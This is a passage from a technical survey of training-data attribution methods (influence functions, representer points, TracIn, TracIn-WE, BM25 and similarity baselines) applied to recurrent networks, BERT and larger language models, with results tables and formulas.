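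Their LSTM test, which they call a preliminary experiment, covered a single film review from the IMDB dataset. The network was 87.5% accurate and correctly classified the review as negative. The training example that most supported this classification was another negative review, and the one that most opposed it was a positive review that used gloomy words to describe a character.

Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, found two faults in the method: its rankings depend on $\lambda$, and different queries in the same class get nearly the same ranking. On a ResNet, a convolutional image classifier, four test photographs had the same top three training images. On a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each text in both directions, two favourable film reviews had the same top three training reviews. Queries in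 one class tend to have similar features, so the weights $\alpha_i$ largely decide the order. If example A's weight is five times example B's, B overtakes A only if B's features match the query's more than five times as well as A's do.

Sui and colleagues proposed a version that does not need the penalty:

1. Start from the trained final layer $\Theta^\dagger$ and take one small step that raises the training loss, which gives $\Theta^*$.
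2. The gradient at $\Theta^\dagger$ is close to zero, so a first-order expansion around $\Theta^*$ gives $\Theta^\dagger\approx\Theta^*-\frac1n\sum_iH^{-1}\nabla L_i(\Theta^*)$.
3. Multiply by the query's features and share the first term equally among the examples. The contribution of example $i$ is $\frac1n\big[\Theta^*-H^{-1}\nabla L_i(\Theta^*)\big]f_q$.

The term with $\Theta^*$ alone is the same for every training example, so it cannot affect the ranking for a query. The rest is an influence function for the class score instead of the loss, computed at slightly shifted weights. The new method should therefore rank examples much as a last-layer influence function does.

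Sui and colleagues ran both representer methods and the influence function on the two networks. They switched 20 to 30% of the training labels, ranked the examples by each one's influence on itself, and corrected the switched labels in that order. They also compared the new method with the influence function on the examples that either method ranked in its top five for a query.

| | ResNet | Bidirectional LSTM |
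|---|---|---|
| Data | Horses and cars from CIFAR-10 | IMDB film reviews |
| Parameters | 272,000 | 4.81 million |
| Test accuracy with correct labels | 100% | 89.8% |
| Test accuracy with switched labels | 89% | 70.9% |
| Extra switched labels found by the new method, compared with the original | About 60 | About 35 |
| Median rank correlation with the influence function | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rank correlation, 10th percentile | 1.00 | 0.90 |
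| Rank correlation, 1st percentile | 0.94 | 0.70 |

The extra labels amount to improvements of about 3% for the ResNet and 1% for the LSTM. The correlations are slightly lower for the LSTM, but each one covers only five to ten examples. With five examples, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9. For a third model, an ensemble of decision trees trained on credit records, the median correlation was −0.14. Replacing the ResNet with an LSTM therefore mattered far less than replacing a neural network with trees.

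For both representer methods, the contributions also added up to almost exactly the network's output, with correlations of at least 0.98 on both networks. This is weak evidence for the individual scores, because on the ResNet the original method's sums stayed equally accurate as $\lambda$ increased from 0.00001 to 0.1, even though the rankings changed.

A more informative check used three training reviews with one word replaced by a similar one, such as "greatest" for "best". The influence function and the new method ranked the unedited review first each time, and the original method never did. This check still tests only whether a method can find a near-copy.

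All three methods used the final layer and treated the LSTM below it as fixed, so the scores involved no backpropagation through time and no curvature of the recurrent weights. When choosing reviews to show as explanations, Sui and colleagues left out those the model misclassified, because such examples have large gradients.

### Large gradients crowd out similar examples

*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) describes an earlier experiment that kept misclassified examples in. It trained an LSTM to read surnames letter by letter and predict which of 18 languages they came from. The dataset had about 20,000 surnames, and the network reached 71% accuracy. For the Russian name Vasyukov, the six names that the influence function ranked highest were all Russian names that the network misclassified as Japanese, such as Bakai and Jugai.

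Barshan and colleagues proposed relative influence, which divides an example's influence by a measure of how much removing it would change the model as a whole. For the surname Vasyukov, the training names with the highest scores all ended in "kov", such as Gasyukov and Haryukov. This result covers only one surname, and the scores again came from the final layer.

Their experiments on images had the same problem on a larger scale. Across the top five training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, ordinary influence selected only 4,869 different training images, and the network gave those training images' correct labels an average probability of 0.51. Relative influence selected about 26,000 different training images, with an average probability above 0.9.

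The examples ranked highest by relative influence looked more sensible but were not more influential. Barshan and colleagues removed the top example for each of 100 test digits and retrained a logistic regression. The loss on the digit rose by 0.0106 on average with ordinary influence and by about 0.0085 with relative influence, a difference well within the margin of error. They did not run this test on the LSTM.

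In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020), Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues made the broadest comparison between convolutional and recurrent networks. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two-layer bidirectional LSTMs on questions (TREC) and news items (AGNews). They checked how often the top-ranked training example belonged to the class the network predicted for the query.

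| Score | MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10, convolutional | Questions, LSTM | News, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 9% | 10% | 29% | 24% |
| Relative influence | 82% | 12% | 99% | 100% |
| Gradient dot product | 30% | 71% | 49% | 76% |
| Gradient cosine | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The image sets have ten classes, the questions six and the news items four. Picking at random would succeed about 10% of the time on the images and 25% on the news, so the influence function did no better than chance on three of the four datasets. Hanawa and colleagues traced this to a few training examples with extremely large gradients, which ranked first for many unrelated queries. Cosine similarity avoids the problem because it ignores the length of the gradient.

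Relative influence seems to work much better on LSTMs than on the CIFAR-10 network, but recurrence is probably not the reason. Logistic regression, which has no recurrent or convolutional layers, gave nearly the same split, with 13% on CIFAR-10, 96% on the questions and 97% on the news, so the data seem to matter more than the architecture.

The test also favours gradient cosine. In logistic regression, an example's gradient is the outer product of its input $x$ and its residual $r$, the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. The cosine of two gradients is therefore

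$$\cos(r,r')\,\cos(x,x').$$

Two examples with the same label always have $\cos(r,r')\ge0$, while examples with different labels often have a negative cosine. A score based on this cosine therefore tends to pick training examples from the right class, whether or not they mattered in training.

A harder version of the test randomly merged the classes into two groups, trained the model to predict the group, and checked whether the top-ranked training example came from the query's original class. With gradient cosine, it did for 97% of queries on MNIST, 43% on CIFAR-10, 81% on the questions and 65% on the news. With the influence function, the figures were 12%, 6%, 31% and 25%.

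K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, argue that tests of this kind are misleading because even an exact copy of the query may not be the most influential training example. If the copy has many neighbours with the same label, removing it changes little, whereas removing an isolated example of another class could move the boundary between the classes.

### RNNRepair

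Xie, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *RNNRepair*, argued that influence functions suit recurrent networks poorly because of vanishing gradients and long-distance dependencies. Their alternative compares hidden states and uses no gradients:

1. Run every training sequence through the trained network and collect the hidden state after each step.
2. Group the states into $K$ clusters with a Gaussian mixture model, which fits $K$ bell-shaped clouds to them. Call the share of a cluster's states that lead to its most common prediction the cluster's stability. Raise $K$ from 1 until the average stability reaches a chosen threshold.
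3. Record each sequence's trace, which lists the clusters it passes through and the inputs it reads.
4. To explain one word of a query, find the training sequences that contain the same word, read from the same cluster.
5. To explain a whole query, describe each step by its cluster, the mix of predictions in that cluster, and the current prediction. The influence score is the similarity between the query's description and the training sequence's.

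Step 4 is meant to distinguish the "point" of a pencil from the "point" in "point at people", because the network should be in a different state when it processes each one. To check the descriptions, Xie and colleagues trained a linear classifier on them. Its accuracy was 97.5% on MNIST, compared with 98.5% for the LSTM, and 89.0% on online comments labelled as toxic or not, compared with 92.1% for a GRU.

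The descriptions therefore keep most of the information the network uses to classify. But the score includes neither the training example's label nor its loss, so it measures whether the network processes two sequences alike and cannot be used to predict whether removing one would raise or lower the loss on the other.

The main comparison with gradient methods used an LSTM with 100 hidden units that read MNIST images one row of 28 pixels at a time. Xie and colleagues kept only the 1s and 7s, relabelled 30% of the training 7s as 1s, and ranked the training images by their influence on the network's test errors. They compared their method with Koh and Liang's influence function and with SGD-influence (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019), which estimates how leaving out an example would have changed the later steps of training.

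SGD-influence found the relabelled images fastest at first. Many of those images had done little harm, because the network still classified them as 7s. When Xie and colleagues counted only the relabelled images that the network classified as 1s, their method and the influence function both did better than SGD-influence.

This result counts against the argument for the method, because the influence function relies on the gradients that were expected to fail. But it is not a hard test of vanishing gradients, because the network reads each image in only 28 steps. The narrower count may also favour RNNRepair. Its descriptions include the network's predictions, so two images that the network classifies as a 1 will tend to have similar descriptions.

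| Method | One-time preparation | Time to analyse the test errors |
|---|---|---|
| RNNRepair | 76 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Influence function | None reported | 70 seconds |
| SGD-influence | None reported | 5,691 seconds |

After building its clusters, RNNRepair was about 60 times faster than the influence function. Including that step, it took 77.5 seconds for a single set of errors, slightly longer than the influence function, so it saves time only when there are two or more sets.

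### Repairing errors with new training data

Xie and colleagues also used their scores to choose new training data. They took 23 MNIST digits that seven networks had all misclassified. For each digit, they found similar training images of the correct class, rotated and shifted them, and kept the new images that scored higher than any similar image of the wrong class. They added these 161 images to the training data and trained 50 networks, which on average classified 11.7 of the 23 digits correctly. The average was 4.3 after adding 161 randomly chosen synthetic images instead, and 1.3 with the original data.

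For text, they looked for words that the network had read from the same cluster in fewer than five training sequences. In one sentence, the network's prediction changed from positive to negative at "lulz", a word it had never read from that state in training. To repair such errors, they inserted the word into $m$ training sentences of the correct class that had passed through the same cluster, then retrained the network. The baseline inserted the word into randomly chosen sentences. The figures are the percentages of errors that retraining corrected, for a GRU on the toxic comments and an LSTM on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences rated for sentiment.

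| Sentences changed, $m$ | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, random choice | 43.6 | 63.2 | 65.9 | 66.4 | 61.4 |
| Comments, RNNRepair | 50.0 | 65.6 | 72.7 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| SST, random choice | 26.1 | 21.7 | 47.8 | 47.8 | 60.9 |
| SST, RNNRepair | 30.4 | 52.2 | 60.9 | 65.2 | 65.2 |

RNNRepair did better than random insertion in every column, by 2 to 30 percentage points. But random insertion alone achieved most of the repairs in nearly every case, probably because it also teaches the network to associate the word with the correct class. The digit and text experiments show that choosing by hidden state works better than choosing at random. Neither compared RNNRepair with an influence function, so they don't show whether it also works better than choosing by gradient.

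### The missing comparison with retraining

None of these LSTM and GRU experiments compared a training example's score with the effect of removing that example. Yeh et al. and Barshan et al. each showed one query, and Hanawa et al. measured similarity. Sui et al. and Xie et al. retrained their networks after correcting labels or adding data. This tests whether a ranking is useful for cleaning or repair, but not whether the scores predict a change in loss, which Koh and Liang tested for logistic regression on MNIST.

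Ghosh and colleagues compared their estimates with refitting on a bidirectional LSTM, but only for its final layer. Alaa and van der Schaar used all the weights of a recurrent network to compute their blockwise intervals, but did not compare the results with retraining.

K and Søgaard question whether retraining is a fair standard. They trained a small convolutional network on 1,000 images of the digits 0 and 1, changed only the random initialization, and compared the scores from each pair of runs. The average correlation was 0.04 for leave-one-out effects, 0.02 for influence functions, 0.78 for TracIn and 0.86 for representer points. They recommend averaging scores over several trained networks.

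Stability alone is a poor reason to prefer a score. A count of the words that two texts share would correlate perfectly between runs, because it ignores the network. Mlodozeniec and colleagues later found that leave-one-out effects contain a usable signal. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was close to zero for single runs but approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of random seeds. The instability is therefore a reason to retrain more times, which is practical for networks as small as Hanawa and colleagues' LSTMs, which have fewer than 30,000 parameters.

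Some other methods came with broad claims but weren't tested on recurrent networks in their main experiments. *HYDRA* (2021) follows each training example's effect through the whole training run and drops the Hessian to save time, which made it about 970 times faster in one trial. Its experiments used three image datasets and two convolutional networks. Garima and colleagues describe TracIn as independent of architecture, which is true of its formula but doesn't establish how accurate it is on an LSTM.

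In 2026, Kaissis and colleagues studied looped transformers, which are also recurrent, but did not remove data and retrain. None of these studies covers state-space models such as Mamba, which also carry a hidden state along the sequence. Mamba's state update is linear in the previous state, unlike an LSTM's, so its gradients may fade differently over time and results from LSTMs may not apply to it.

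## Choosing layers and baselines for text classifiers

Anyone applying attribution to a text classifier must choose which weights to take gradients from and which simpler ranking of training examples to use as a baseline. Most of the evidence on both choices comes from BERT, a transformer that is first trained on unlabelled text, then given an output layer and trained further (fine-tuned) for one task.

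### The last-layer shortcut

Many attribution studies on images and text compute gradients only for the last layer, as several of the LSTM experiments did. As in logistic regression, the gradient is the outer product of the residual $r$ and the layer's input, here the features $f$ from the rest of the network. The dot product of two gradients is therefore

$$\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(q)=(r_z\cdot r_q)\,(f_z\cdot f_q).$$

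Both factors come from a forward pass, with no backpropagation through the rest of the network. The standard BERT has about 110 million parameters, but its output layer for a two-class task has only about 1,500 weights. Storing one gradient for each of 50,000 texts would take about 22 terabytes for the whole model and 0.3 gigabytes for the last layer. Using only the last layer also saves time. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) needed about five minutes per query for an influence function over BERT's top five layers, and less than a hundredth of a second for the last layer alone.

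### The cancellation argument

*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) argues that the last layer is a poor choice for text because gradients from different examples can cancel during training and still produce large attribution scores.

Suppose two training texts pull an output bias in opposite directions, with gradients of +1 and −1. The pulls cancel, so the bias never moves. TracIn nevertheless gives both texts a nonzero score through the bias for any query whose own bias gradient is not zero. Yeh and colleagues measure this with a cancellation ratio, which compares the total length of the individual updates to weights $W$ with the distance that the weights moved between checkpoints:

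$$C(W)=\frac{\sum_k\sum_i\eta_k\,\lVert\partial L(z_i)/\partial W_k\rVert}{\sum_k\lVert W_{k+1}-W_k\rVert}.$$

They expect high ratios in late layers because nearly every text uses the same weights there, whereas early layers respond to features that fewer texts share.

To test this, they trained a small convolutional network on AGNews, a four-class news dataset. For each query, they removed the $k$ training texts with the highest scores, retrained, and recorded the change in the output for the correct class, averaged over several values of $k$. The output should fall if those texts supported the prediction. Removing the lowest-scoring texts, the opponents, should raise it.

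| Layer used for TracIn | Average cosine between texts' gradients | Cancellation ratio | Change without supporters | Change without opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 0.21 | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

The last layer did badly, and removing its supposed opponents lowered the output instead of raising it. Using all layers worked about as well as using only the first, the embeddings, so the main reason to use the embeddings alone is that they take less compute. Testing four layers of one network is also not enough to separate the effect of cancellation from the effect of depth.

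The biases give cleaner evidence. Including them in the all-layer score weakened the effect of removing supporters from −0.065 to −0.036, although they made up only 102 of the network's 21,222 parameters outside the embeddings. The table leaves them out.

### TracIn on word embeddings

Yeh and colleagues' method, TracIn-WE, applies TracIn to the table of word embeddings, the vectors at the network's input. The table is large, with 23 million parameters in the standard BERT, but a text's gradient is zero in every row whose word the text does not contain. Only shared words contribute to the dot product:

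$$\mathrm{TracIn\text{-}WE}(z,q)=\sum_k\eta_k\sum_{w\in z\cap q}\frac{\partial L(z,\theta_k)}{\partial e_w}\cdot\frac{\partial L(q,\theta_k)}{\partial e_w}.$$

Here $e_w$ is the embedding of word $w$. The published formula has a minus sign in front, but the scores worked out in the paper fit the formula without it.

This example uses invented gradients and a model whose embeddings each have two numbers. The training review "the plot is dull" and the query "the dull ending" are both labelled unfavourable.

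| Shared word | Gradient in training review | Gradient in query | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.01 |
| dull | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.70 |

The score is 0.71 times the learning rate, and almost all of it comes from "dull". "Plot", "is" and "ending" add nothing because each occurs in only one of the texts. If the query were labelled "favourable", its gradients would point the opposite way and the score would be negative. If the query read "the dreary ending", the texts would share only "the" and the score would be close to zero, although the meaning is the same.

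TracIn-WE takes account of context as well as shared words, because each word's gradient passes back through the whole network. In one of Yeh and colleagues' examples, the gradients for "not" had a dot product of 0.34 between two sentences that used it as a plain negation, but −0.05 between one of those sentences and a third that used it in "not only … but".

The word-by-word scores also help with debugging. One training comment, labelled non-toxic, told readers who were "too lazy" to fix tags to "end it". Its score for one toxic comment was −9.2, which counted against the correct label, and "lazy" contributed −7.6 of that. Its score for another toxic comment, which mentioned lazy summer days and ending one's life, was −3.45, of which "end" contributed −3.12.

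BERT adds a start and an end token to every text, so any two texts share at least those. An LSTM classifier may have no such tokens, and then two texts with no words in common get a score of exactly zero. An LSTM's gradients for early words may also vanish. Yeh and colleagues did not test a recurrent network.

### Deletion tests on BERT

The main experiments repeated the deletion test on transformers fine-tuned on three datasets. Two of them, toxic comments and news, had 50,000 training texts each. Yeh and colleagues used 40 queries for the comments and 100 for the news, and removed 10 to 100 texts at a time. For the comments, they retrained ten times at each setting. The third dataset, MNLI, had about 400,000 sentence pairs for inference, the task of deciding whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They removed 20 to 5,000 pairs for each of 30 queries.

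They also built a baseline from TF-IDF, which measures shared words and gives rare words more weight. They multiplied it by $r_z\cdot r_q$ to distinguish supporters from opponents. The figures are the changes in the output after removing supporters and after removing opponents.

| Model and data | Last-layer TracIn | TF-IDF baseline | TracIn-WE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, toxic comments | −0.013 / +0.023 | −0.067 / +0.063 | −0.100 / +0.149 |
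| BERT, news | −0.021 / +0.028 | −0.090 / +0.072 | −0.166 / +0.130 |
| BERT, inference | +0.006 / +0.026 | −0.004 / +0.005 | −0.198 / +0.169 |
| RoBERTa, toxic comments | +0.001 / +0.003 | −0.001 / +0.006 | −0.030 / +0.033 |

The inference row uses a version of TracIn-WE that takes less compute and keeps only the ten positions with the largest gradients in each text. RoBERTa is a later variant of BERT.

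TracIn-WE had the largest effect in every row. On the comments and news datasets, the word-overlap baseline also beat last-layer TracIn by a factor of about two to five. Comparing TracIn-WE only with last-layer methods would therefore have overestimated how much the gradients contributed.

Yeh and colleagues also limited each method to the 5,000 training comments that shared the fewest words with the query. With ordinary fine-tuning, removing comments from this pool did not change the predictions, whichever method picked them. They then froze the embeddings during training and found small effects of −0.018 for TracIn-WE and −0.006 for last-layer TracIn. TracIn-WE's advantage disappeared when they dropped the start and end tokens and other frequent words from the score. Since frozen embeddings do not change in training, TracIn-WE here measured how similar two gradients were, rather than the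 effect of training through those weights.

In an appendix, *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* uses the scores to group news items that 20 models had often misclassified. One group held baseball reports misclassified as world news, and another held business items about Oracle's takeover of PeopleSoft misclassified as technology. The groups are useful for finding systematic errors, but the items in each group share such distinctive words that a text search might also have found them.

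### The reply from 2025

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute both the cancellation ratio and the preference for embeddings. They object that the ratio describes a whole layer at once. In their models, the embeddings had the lowest average ratio, but individual weights for frequent words received large gradients that cancelled completely. Across layers, the ratio correlated weakly with the accuracy of retrained models, between −0.4 and 0.3.

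They also prove that adding a weight with high cancellation can widen the gap between the scores of a mislabelled text and a clean one. In the two-text example, if a query has a bias gradient of +1, the texts with gradients of +1 and −1 get opposite scores, so the bias separates them even though it never moved in training. If one text were removed, the other's gradient would no longer be cancelled and the bias would move, so a weight that didn't change in training can still contribute to a leave-one-out effect. The theorem covers only some queries, and Vitel and Chhabra note that for others the extra weight narrows the gap.

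Their experiments used RoBERTa and three larger language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on eight classification tasks. The models learned through LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. For each task, Vitel and Chhabra did the following:

1. Take up to 4,500 training texts and switch 20% of the labels.
2. Train the model, then score each training text by its influence on 500 validation texts, separately for each group of layers.
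3. Remove the 30% of training texts with the lowest scores.
4. Retrain and measure accuracy on test data, repeating the whole procedure with ten random seeds.

With scores averaged in the usual way, the best layers were the early and middle attention layers in the larger models and mostly the later attention layers in RoBERTa, although TracIn itself did best on RoBERTa's embeddings. In a separate test of whether scores match training instructions to queries of the same kind, the best layers were generally the 20th to 24th.

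Vitel and Chhabra also replaced averaging with voting. Each validation text, at each layer, gives $k$ votes to the training text with the lowest score, $k-1$ to the next lowest, and so on down to zero. The texts with the most votes are removed first. Validation texts that the model misclassifies do not vote. For TracIn on Mistral 7B, these are the accuracies averaged over the eight tasks:

| Weights used | Averaged scores | Voting |
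|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings, ten strongest tokens | 75.1% | 77.9% |
| Layers 1–8 | 75.2% | 78.6% |
| Layers 9–16 | 73.3% | 78.2% |
| Layers 17–24 | 70.8% | 77.7% |
| Layers 25–32 | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Output layer | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| All | 70.2% | 78.3% |

A perfect filter, which removes every switched label, reached 81.9%. The choice of layer made a difference of five percentage points under averaging but less than one under voting, so the way of combining scores mattered more than the layer. Because the output layer is a single layer, its 7.5-point gain must come from how voting combines the validation texts, which stops a few texts with large gradients from dominating. However, voting generally made gradient cosine worse on Mistral.

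When scores were averaged, no combination of method and layer clearly beat removing 30% of the texts at random on Llama-3.2 1B, the smallest of the three larger models. Random removal gave an average accuracy of 76.3%, and last-layer TracIn gave 68.9%. Cosine scores with voting did beat random removal, but on two layers that Vitel and Chhabra picked because those layers had detected the most switched labels.

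The two papers agree that the last layer does badly when scores are averaged. They disagree about the best alternative, largely because they use the scores for different purposes. Yeh and colleagues removed at most 100 of 50,000 comments or news items to change the prediction for one query, and a few texts with the same telling words can do that. Vitel and Chhabra removed almost a third of a dataset to raise average accuracy, which requires scores that distinguish wrong labels from right ones whatever words the texts contain. They also froze the embeddings in training, which may have put embedding scores at a disadvantage. Voting doesn't change the order at the bottom of the ranking for a single query scored at a single layer, because there is only one set of scores.

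Neither result necessarily extends to text generation. Yeh and colleagues limit their claim to models trained throughout for a single classification output. Many language models also use the same table for input embeddings and output predictions, so every row gets a gradient from every text and the sum is no longer limited to shared words.

### BM25 and representation similarity

Two baselines need no gradients at all. BM25 is a standard text-search formula, which researchers also use as a baseline when they trace facts to documents. It adds up a weight for each query word that occurs in the training text:

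$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,z)=\sum_{w\in q}\mathrm{idf}(w)\,\frac{n_w(z)\,(k_1+1)}{n_w(z)+k_1\big(1-b+b\,|z|/\bar\ell\,\big)}.$$

Here $n_w(z)$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in $z$, $|z|$ is the length of $z$, $\bar\ell$ is the average length, and $\mathrm{idf}(w)$ is larger for rarer words. The constant $k_1$, usually between 1.2 and 2, limits how much repeating a word raises the score, and $b$, usually 0.75, corrects for length. In the review example, "dull" would again account for nearly all of the score. But BM25 would give the same score if the query's label were switched, because it uses neither the labels nor the model.

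Representation similarity compares features inside the trained model, for instance by the cosine of $f_z$ and $f_q$. For an LSTM, the features can be the final hidden state. The last-layer gradient score is the dot product $f_z\cdot f_q$ multiplied by $r_z\cdot r_q$, which reflects the labels and the size of the model's errors. Multiplying either baseline by $r_z\cdot r_q$, as Yeh and colleagues did with TF-IDF, lets it separate supporters from opponents with almost no extra computation.

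Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared representation similarity with gradient methods on BERT, using film-review sentences from SST and 10,000 pairs from MNLI. For each of 50 queries, they removed the top 50 or 500 training examples, retrained, and measured the change in the probability of the class the model had originally predicted.

| Method | Sentiment, 50 removed | Sentiment, 500 removed | Inference, 50 removed | Inference, 500 removed |
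|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Feature distance | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Feature cosine | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| Influence function | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
| Relative influence | −0.071 | −0.537 | −0.068 | −0.347 |
| Gradient dot product | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |
| Gradient cosine | −0.082 | −0.528 | −0.030 | −0.279 |

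On the sentiment task, similarity did about as well as the gradient methods. On the inference task, similarity did better when 50 examples were removed, but the influence function and the gradient dot product did better when 500 were removed. The methods' rankings were only modestly correlated, so quite different lists of examples could have equally large effects.

All gradient methods in the table used only the last layer. Scores from the top five layers gave nearly the same order as scores from the last layer, but all five are late layers, so this result does not contradict Yeh and colleagues' argument for using the embeddings.

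The fault that Hanawa and colleagues found on LSTMs also appeared on BERT. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues used each SST training sentence as a query, the influence function ranked that same sentence first in about one in 7,000 cases, because a few sentences with large gradients took the top ranks. Gradient cosine ranked it first in 96% of cases, and feature distance did so every time.

### Sentiment and inference

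In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) took gradients from more of the network. They fine-tuned the last four of BERT's twelve layers and the output layer on 10,000 examples per task, and computed the influence function with LiSSA, which took about ten minutes per query. Removing the most supportive 10% of the training data lowered the model's confidence by 6.0 percentage points on the sentiment task, compared with 1.7 for random removal. On the inference task, it lowered confidence by 11.6 points, while random removal changed it by 0.1.

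These results show that the scores carry information about retraining, but not that the gradients were necessary, because the experiments removed 1,000 examples at a time and had no similarity baseline.

Han and colleagues also compared influence with saliency, which measures how strongly each word of the query affects the prediction. In sentiment classification, training examples that contained the query's most salient word tended to have high influence, but in natural language inference the pattern was reversed. This fits the TF-IDF results, where word overlap worked well on comments and news but failed on MNLI. Whether one sentence implies another depends on how their words relate, so shared words are much less useful for identifying which training pairs matter.

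BM25 scores training examples by the words they share with the query, so it cannot detect word overlap between the two sentences of a training pair. This overlap matters because inference models often predict that the first sentence implies the second when the two share most of their words. For the query pair "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager", the most influential training pairs were about other subjects, but their two sentences also overlapped heavily. When Han and colleagues added a negation to the second sentence of such queries, the link between influence and overlap weakened to about a sixth of its strength. They caution that finding a pattern among influential examples does not prove that the model relied on it.

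Representation similarity can also find this pattern. Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked at queries that a model had wrongly classified as implications. The average word overlap between the two sentences in the top-ranked training pair was 56% when ranked by feature cosine, 55% by gradient cosine and 43% by the last-layer influence function, compared with 40% for a random pair. Ranking by similarity under a general-purpose sentence encoder gave 38%, so the useful information was in the fine-tuned model's features rather than in the text alone.

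### A dropout method on BERT and VGGNet

Few methods have had a direct trial on both images and text. Kobayashi, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance*, tested one on BERT and on VGGNet, a convolutional image classifier. Dropout switches off random units during training. Their version, turn-over dropout, gives each training example $z$ a fixed mask $m(z)$ that switches off the same half of the units whenever $z$ comes up. That half never learns from $z$. Flipping the mask to $\tilde m(z)$ after training gives a network that stands in for one trained without $z$:

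$$\hat I(z,q)=L\big(q,f^{\tilde m(z)}\big)-L\big(q,f^{m(z)}\big).$$

Each score takes two forward passes and no gradients. Scoring 10,000 examples for one BERT query took 35 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for Han and colleagues' influence function.

The masks lowered BERT's accuracy on SST from 90.0% to 88.3% with 5,000 training sentences, but only from 90.5% to 90.2% with 20,000. They lowered VGGNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.0% to 86.2%, and adding ordinary dropout raised it to 91.3%. Training was unstable when the masks covered every layer of either network, so Kobayashi and colleagues masked only small added modules and the output layer in BERT, and only the layers after the eleventh in VGGNet. VGGNet's early layers therefore still learned from every image.

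Kobayashi and colleagues supported their VGGNet scores with a few plausible pairs, such as birds misclassified as airplanes and the airplane photographs they resemble. For BERT, they also tested whether the scores could be used to clean data. They trained on film reviews, tested on electronics reviews, and removed the 1% of training examples with the most harmful scores. Accuracy rose from 77.0% to 78.3%, while random removal gave 76.8%, with standard deviations of up to 1.1 points over four runs. They did not check individual scores against retraining for either model. In an LSTM, an example's mask would have to stay the same at every time step, or the example would train both halves of the recurrent weights.

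### What to compute first

For a new text classifier, the best methods to try first are BM25 and the cosine similarity of the trained model's features, each multiplied by $r_z\cdot r_q$ or limited to training texts with the label the model predicted. Both take seconds. If neither explains the prediction, the next step is TracIn-WE for a single query, or gradients from several groups of layers, combined by voting, for cleaning a dataset. Last-layer gradients are a weak test of whether gradients help because they are so closely related to feature similarity.

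If the same few training texts come top for many unrelated queries, the gradients need normalising.

A deletion test can show whether gradients add anything beyond a baseline. For a few dozen queries, the test involves removing the top $k$ texts ranked by gradients and retraining with several random seeds, then doing the same for the best baseline and for random texts with the same label. If removing the gradient-ranked texts changes the predictions no more than removing the baseline's, the baseline is enough for that classifier and that $k$. The test should use more than one value of $k$, because on MNLI the method that did better at 50 removals was not the one that did better at 500.

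## Turning token gradients into a score for a document

A classifier gives one loss per example, but a language model gives one per token. A document's score therefore depends on how one weights the token gradients, whether one sums or averages them, and how one scales the result. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, by Yu, Wang and colleagues, tests these choices on invented facts, where it is clear which documents should score highest.

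### Splitting a score by token

Any score that is linear in the training gradient splits into one term per position, much as TracIn splits by loop. For a single weight matrix $W$, the split takes three steps:

1. At position $t$, the matrix receives an input $a_t$, and backpropagation returns a signal $\delta_t$ at its output. The document's gradient for $W$ is $\sum_t\delta_ta_t^\top$.
2. Multiply the query's gradient by the inverse curvature and arrange the result as a matrix $R$ of the same shape as $W$. For a plain dot product of gradients, $R$ is the query's gradient itself.
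3. Multiply $R$ and the document's gradient entry by entry and add up the products:

$$\Big\langle R,\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_ta_t^\top\Big\rangle=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t^\top R\,a_t.$$

A token's score is the sum of its terms over all weight matrices. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library, applies the split to gradient dot products, K-FAC and EK-FAC. The standard version of TRAK projects the whole document's gradient at once, so it keeps no separate terms.

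Each term mixes the losses on several later tokens. One could instead compute a separate gradient for each token's loss. The total document score would be the same, but this would take one backward pass per token, whereas a single backward pass supplies the terms for all positions. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) judged that separate losses would take too much computation, so *LESS*, their method for choosing fine-tuning data, scores whole sequences.

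Token scores help locate the relevant part of a long document. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) displays only the sentences whose average token score is at least a tenth of the highest token score in the document. But Grosse and colleagues learned little from whether an individual token's score was positive or negative.

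### Why confident predictions lose their gradient

Language models train on the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. Let $z_i$ be the model's raw score for token $i$, let $p_i$ be its probability, and let $y$ be the correct token. The derivatives of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z_y}=-(1-p),\qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z_i}=p_i\quad(i\neq y).$$

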